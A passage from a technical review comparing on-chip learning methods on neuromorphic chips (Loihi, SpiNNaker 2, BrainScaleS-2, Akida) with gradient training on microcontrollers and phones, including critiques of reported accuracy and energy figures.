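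In their reply to the critique, Moyal, Imam and Cleland (2024) agreed that the dataset has these flaws but argued that they didn't matter, because the experiment used one sniff per gas and added its own noise. They also agreed that the network doesn't recognise a separate release of the same gas. They explained that the sensors were spread over more than a metre, so each release gave each sensor a very different concentration. The brain has an earlier processing stage that compensates for concentration, and the Loihi network left it out.

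They objected mainly to the matching program, which always picks one of the ten gases. It therefore classified all 100 random patterns as known gases, while the Loihi network rejected 99 of them. Adding 1 to every reading also made exact matching useless. When they rewrote the program to measure distance and reject poor matches, it got only 8.2% right on their benchmark. These results show that exact matching is fragile, but they don't settle whether the original test was hard. Requiring a minimum number of exact matches might have rejected the random patterns without hurting accuracy on the original test.

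Both groups agree that the network can restore a damaged copy of a pattern it has stored, but hasn't been able to recognise the same gas when someone releases it again, which a gas detector has to do.

### Learning gestures and objects on Loihi

Another group of experiments on Loihi uses an error signal. Surrogate-gradient online error-triggered learning (SOEL) is a three-factor rule that changes only the last layer:

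Δw = η · p · y

Here p is the sending neuron's trace and y is the error, the difference between the number of spikes the receiving neuron should have produced and the number it produced. If the error is below a threshold, the chip skips the update to save memory writes. Suppose a neuron should fire 20 times in a time window and the threshold is 5. If it fires 12 times, the error is 8, and with p = 0.5 and η = 0.01 the weight rises by 0.04. If it fires 17 times, the error is 3 and the weight doesn't change. A small general-purpose processor on the chip computes the errors and passes them to the learning circuits.

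In *Online Few-shot Gesture Learning on a Neuromorphic Processor* (2020), Loihi used the local rule SOEL to learn new hand gestures from event-camera recordings. It reached 64.7% accuracy with one example of each gesture and 80.2% with 20, while a last layer trained by gradient descent reached 83.5% and 91.2%. In a live demonstration, the system also learned from gestures made by one person.

Stewart, Neumeier and colleagues (2024), in *Emulating Brain-like Rapid Learning in Neuromorphic Edge Computing*, closed most of this type of gap by preparing the network for the rule. A GPU runs an accurate simulation of the chip. It picks five classes, applies the SOEL update to the last layer using one example of each, and measures the error on other examples. Backpropagation through time then adjusts the network's starting weights to reduce the error left after the SOEL update. The GPU repeats this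 with many groups of five classes. On the chip, the network can then learn five new classes with one small update to its last layer.

The table gives accuracy after one example per class, where guessing would score 20%. The GPU version in the second column has the same eight-bit weights and way of resetting neurons as Loihi.

| Task | Gradient learning on a GPU | Same, with Loihi's limits | SOEL on Loihi | Nearest neighbour |
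|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of digits | 98.2% | 91.5% | 93.3% | 83.0% |
| Pairs of sign-language letters | 96.0% | 92.4% | 91.3% | 39.6% |
| Person and gesture | 95.1% | 95.1% | 97.1% | 23.2% |

Loihi scores within two points of the GPU version that has the same limits, and scores vary by one to four points between trials. On the two tasks where Loihi trails the unrestricted GPU version, the chip's number format and neuron design account for most or all of the loss, so the learning rule contributes little to it. The nearest-neighbour method is a weak baseline because it is not pretrained.

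The new classes were also quite similar to the old ones. In the digit task, a new class is a new pair of digits, and the network has almost certainly seen each digit in other pairs. Stewart and colleagues say that accuracy drops drastically on tasks unlike those used in pretraining, such as the same recordings turned upside down, and that the network forgets earlier classes after several rounds of learning.

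Their energy figures are inconsistent. For the digit task, they report that learning one sample takes 10.6 milliseconds at a total power of 16 milliwatts, which works out to 0.17 millijoules. The same table lists 9.34 millijoules, about 55 times as much. The higher figure would require almost 0.9 watts, so it may include power used by the rest of the board. The other two tasks show the same discrepancy.

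Intel has also used Loihi to teach a simulated robot to recognise objects. An event camera makes small movements, like those of an eye, to produce spikes from a still object. A single layer learns, and the network adds neurons when it sees a new object or a new view of a known one. Intel reports that learning an object took up to 175 times less energy than with conventional methods on a CPU, with similar or better speed and accuracy. That is the best case, and as with the prototypes in the later Loihi 2 study, the ratio reflects both a different chip and a different algorithm.

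### SpiNNaker 2 and BrainScaleS-2

SpiNNaker 2, a European system that succeeds the SpiNNaker machine, also learns on the chip. Each chip has 152 small programmable processors, so its learning rules are ordinary software and can be changed at any time. The Dresden company SpiNNcloud put machines built from these chips on sale in 2024, but they are meant for laboratories and data centres rather than small devices.

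Rostami and colleagues (2022), in *E-prop on SpiNNaker 2*, trained a recurrent spiking network on a prototype of the SpiNNaker 2 chip to recognise spoken words. The network reached 91.1% accuracy on the Speech Commands recordings. Training its roughly 25,000 weights took 680 KB of memory, or about 27 bytes per weight, partly because e-prop stores traces for every connection. The whole network learned on the chip, whereas only the last layer learns in the Akida tutorial.

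BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, uses analog neurons that run about 1,000 times faster than biological ones. At each connection, a small circuit measures how closely the sending and receiving spikes follow each other. A programmable processor on the same chip uses these measurements to calculate the weight changes, so researchers can implement many versions of STDP. In *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2019), Wunderlich and colleagues used a prototype with 32 neurons to learn a simplified version of Pong by reward-modulated STDP. The chip ran at least ten times faster than a desktop computer simulating the same spiking network and used about a thousandth of the energy. An ordinary program could learn such a simple game with far less computation than that simulation.

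### Gradient training on microcontrollers and phones

Devices can also learn by gradient descent on ordinary processors. When a device has little memory, the obstacle is usually storing the activations xⱼ needed for the weight gradients δᵢ·xⱼ. But each neuron usually also has a bias, a constant added to its weighted sum, whose gradient is just δᵢ. A program can therefore adjust the biases of many layers without storing their activations, and adjust the weights of only the few layers where that helps most.

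Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory*. Before training starts, their program removes the parts of the backward pass it doesn't need. It trains the network with eight-bit numbers and rescales the gradients to keep training stable. Using less than 256 KB of working memory, an ordinary microcontroller adapted a pretrained convolutional network to detect whether a picture contains a person, as accurately as training in the cloud did. The microcontroller needs no special learning circuits, and the method can change layers inside the feature extractor, which Akida's rule can't do.

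Gradient descent is even easier if only the last layer learns. In Akida's keyword example, three new words would add 195 numbers (3 × 64 weights and three biases). Learning from one clip would take about 390 multiply-adds, half to calculate the three outputs and half to update the weights. Running the feature extractor on that clip takes about 2.5 million, based on the published layer sizes. Even if gradient descent went over the stored features 100 times, learning would add less than 2% to the computation.

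The layer could still forget the old words. Replay would help, and each stored example takes only 64 bits in this network, so 1,000 old clips would fit in 8 KB. Nobody has published this comparison for the Akida example, so it isn't known whether gradient descent would beat the local rule on the new words. But the last layer's learning rule has little effect on the total energy, so if Akida saves energy on such a task, most of the saving has to come from running the feature extractor efficiently.

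Gradient training also has better evidence of everyday use. *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (Hard et al., 2018) describes how Google trained the next-word predictions of its Gboard keyboard on users' phones. A phone takes part only when it is charging, idle and on an unmetered network. It improves its copy of the model by gradient descent on text the user has typed, then sends the weight changes to a server, which averages them across many phones. The typed text stays on the phone. Apple has allowed iPhone apps to fine-tune models on the phone by gradient descent since 2019. Phones have far more memory and power than the small sensors that Akida and Loihi are designed for, but gradient training already runs on a microcontroller in that market too.
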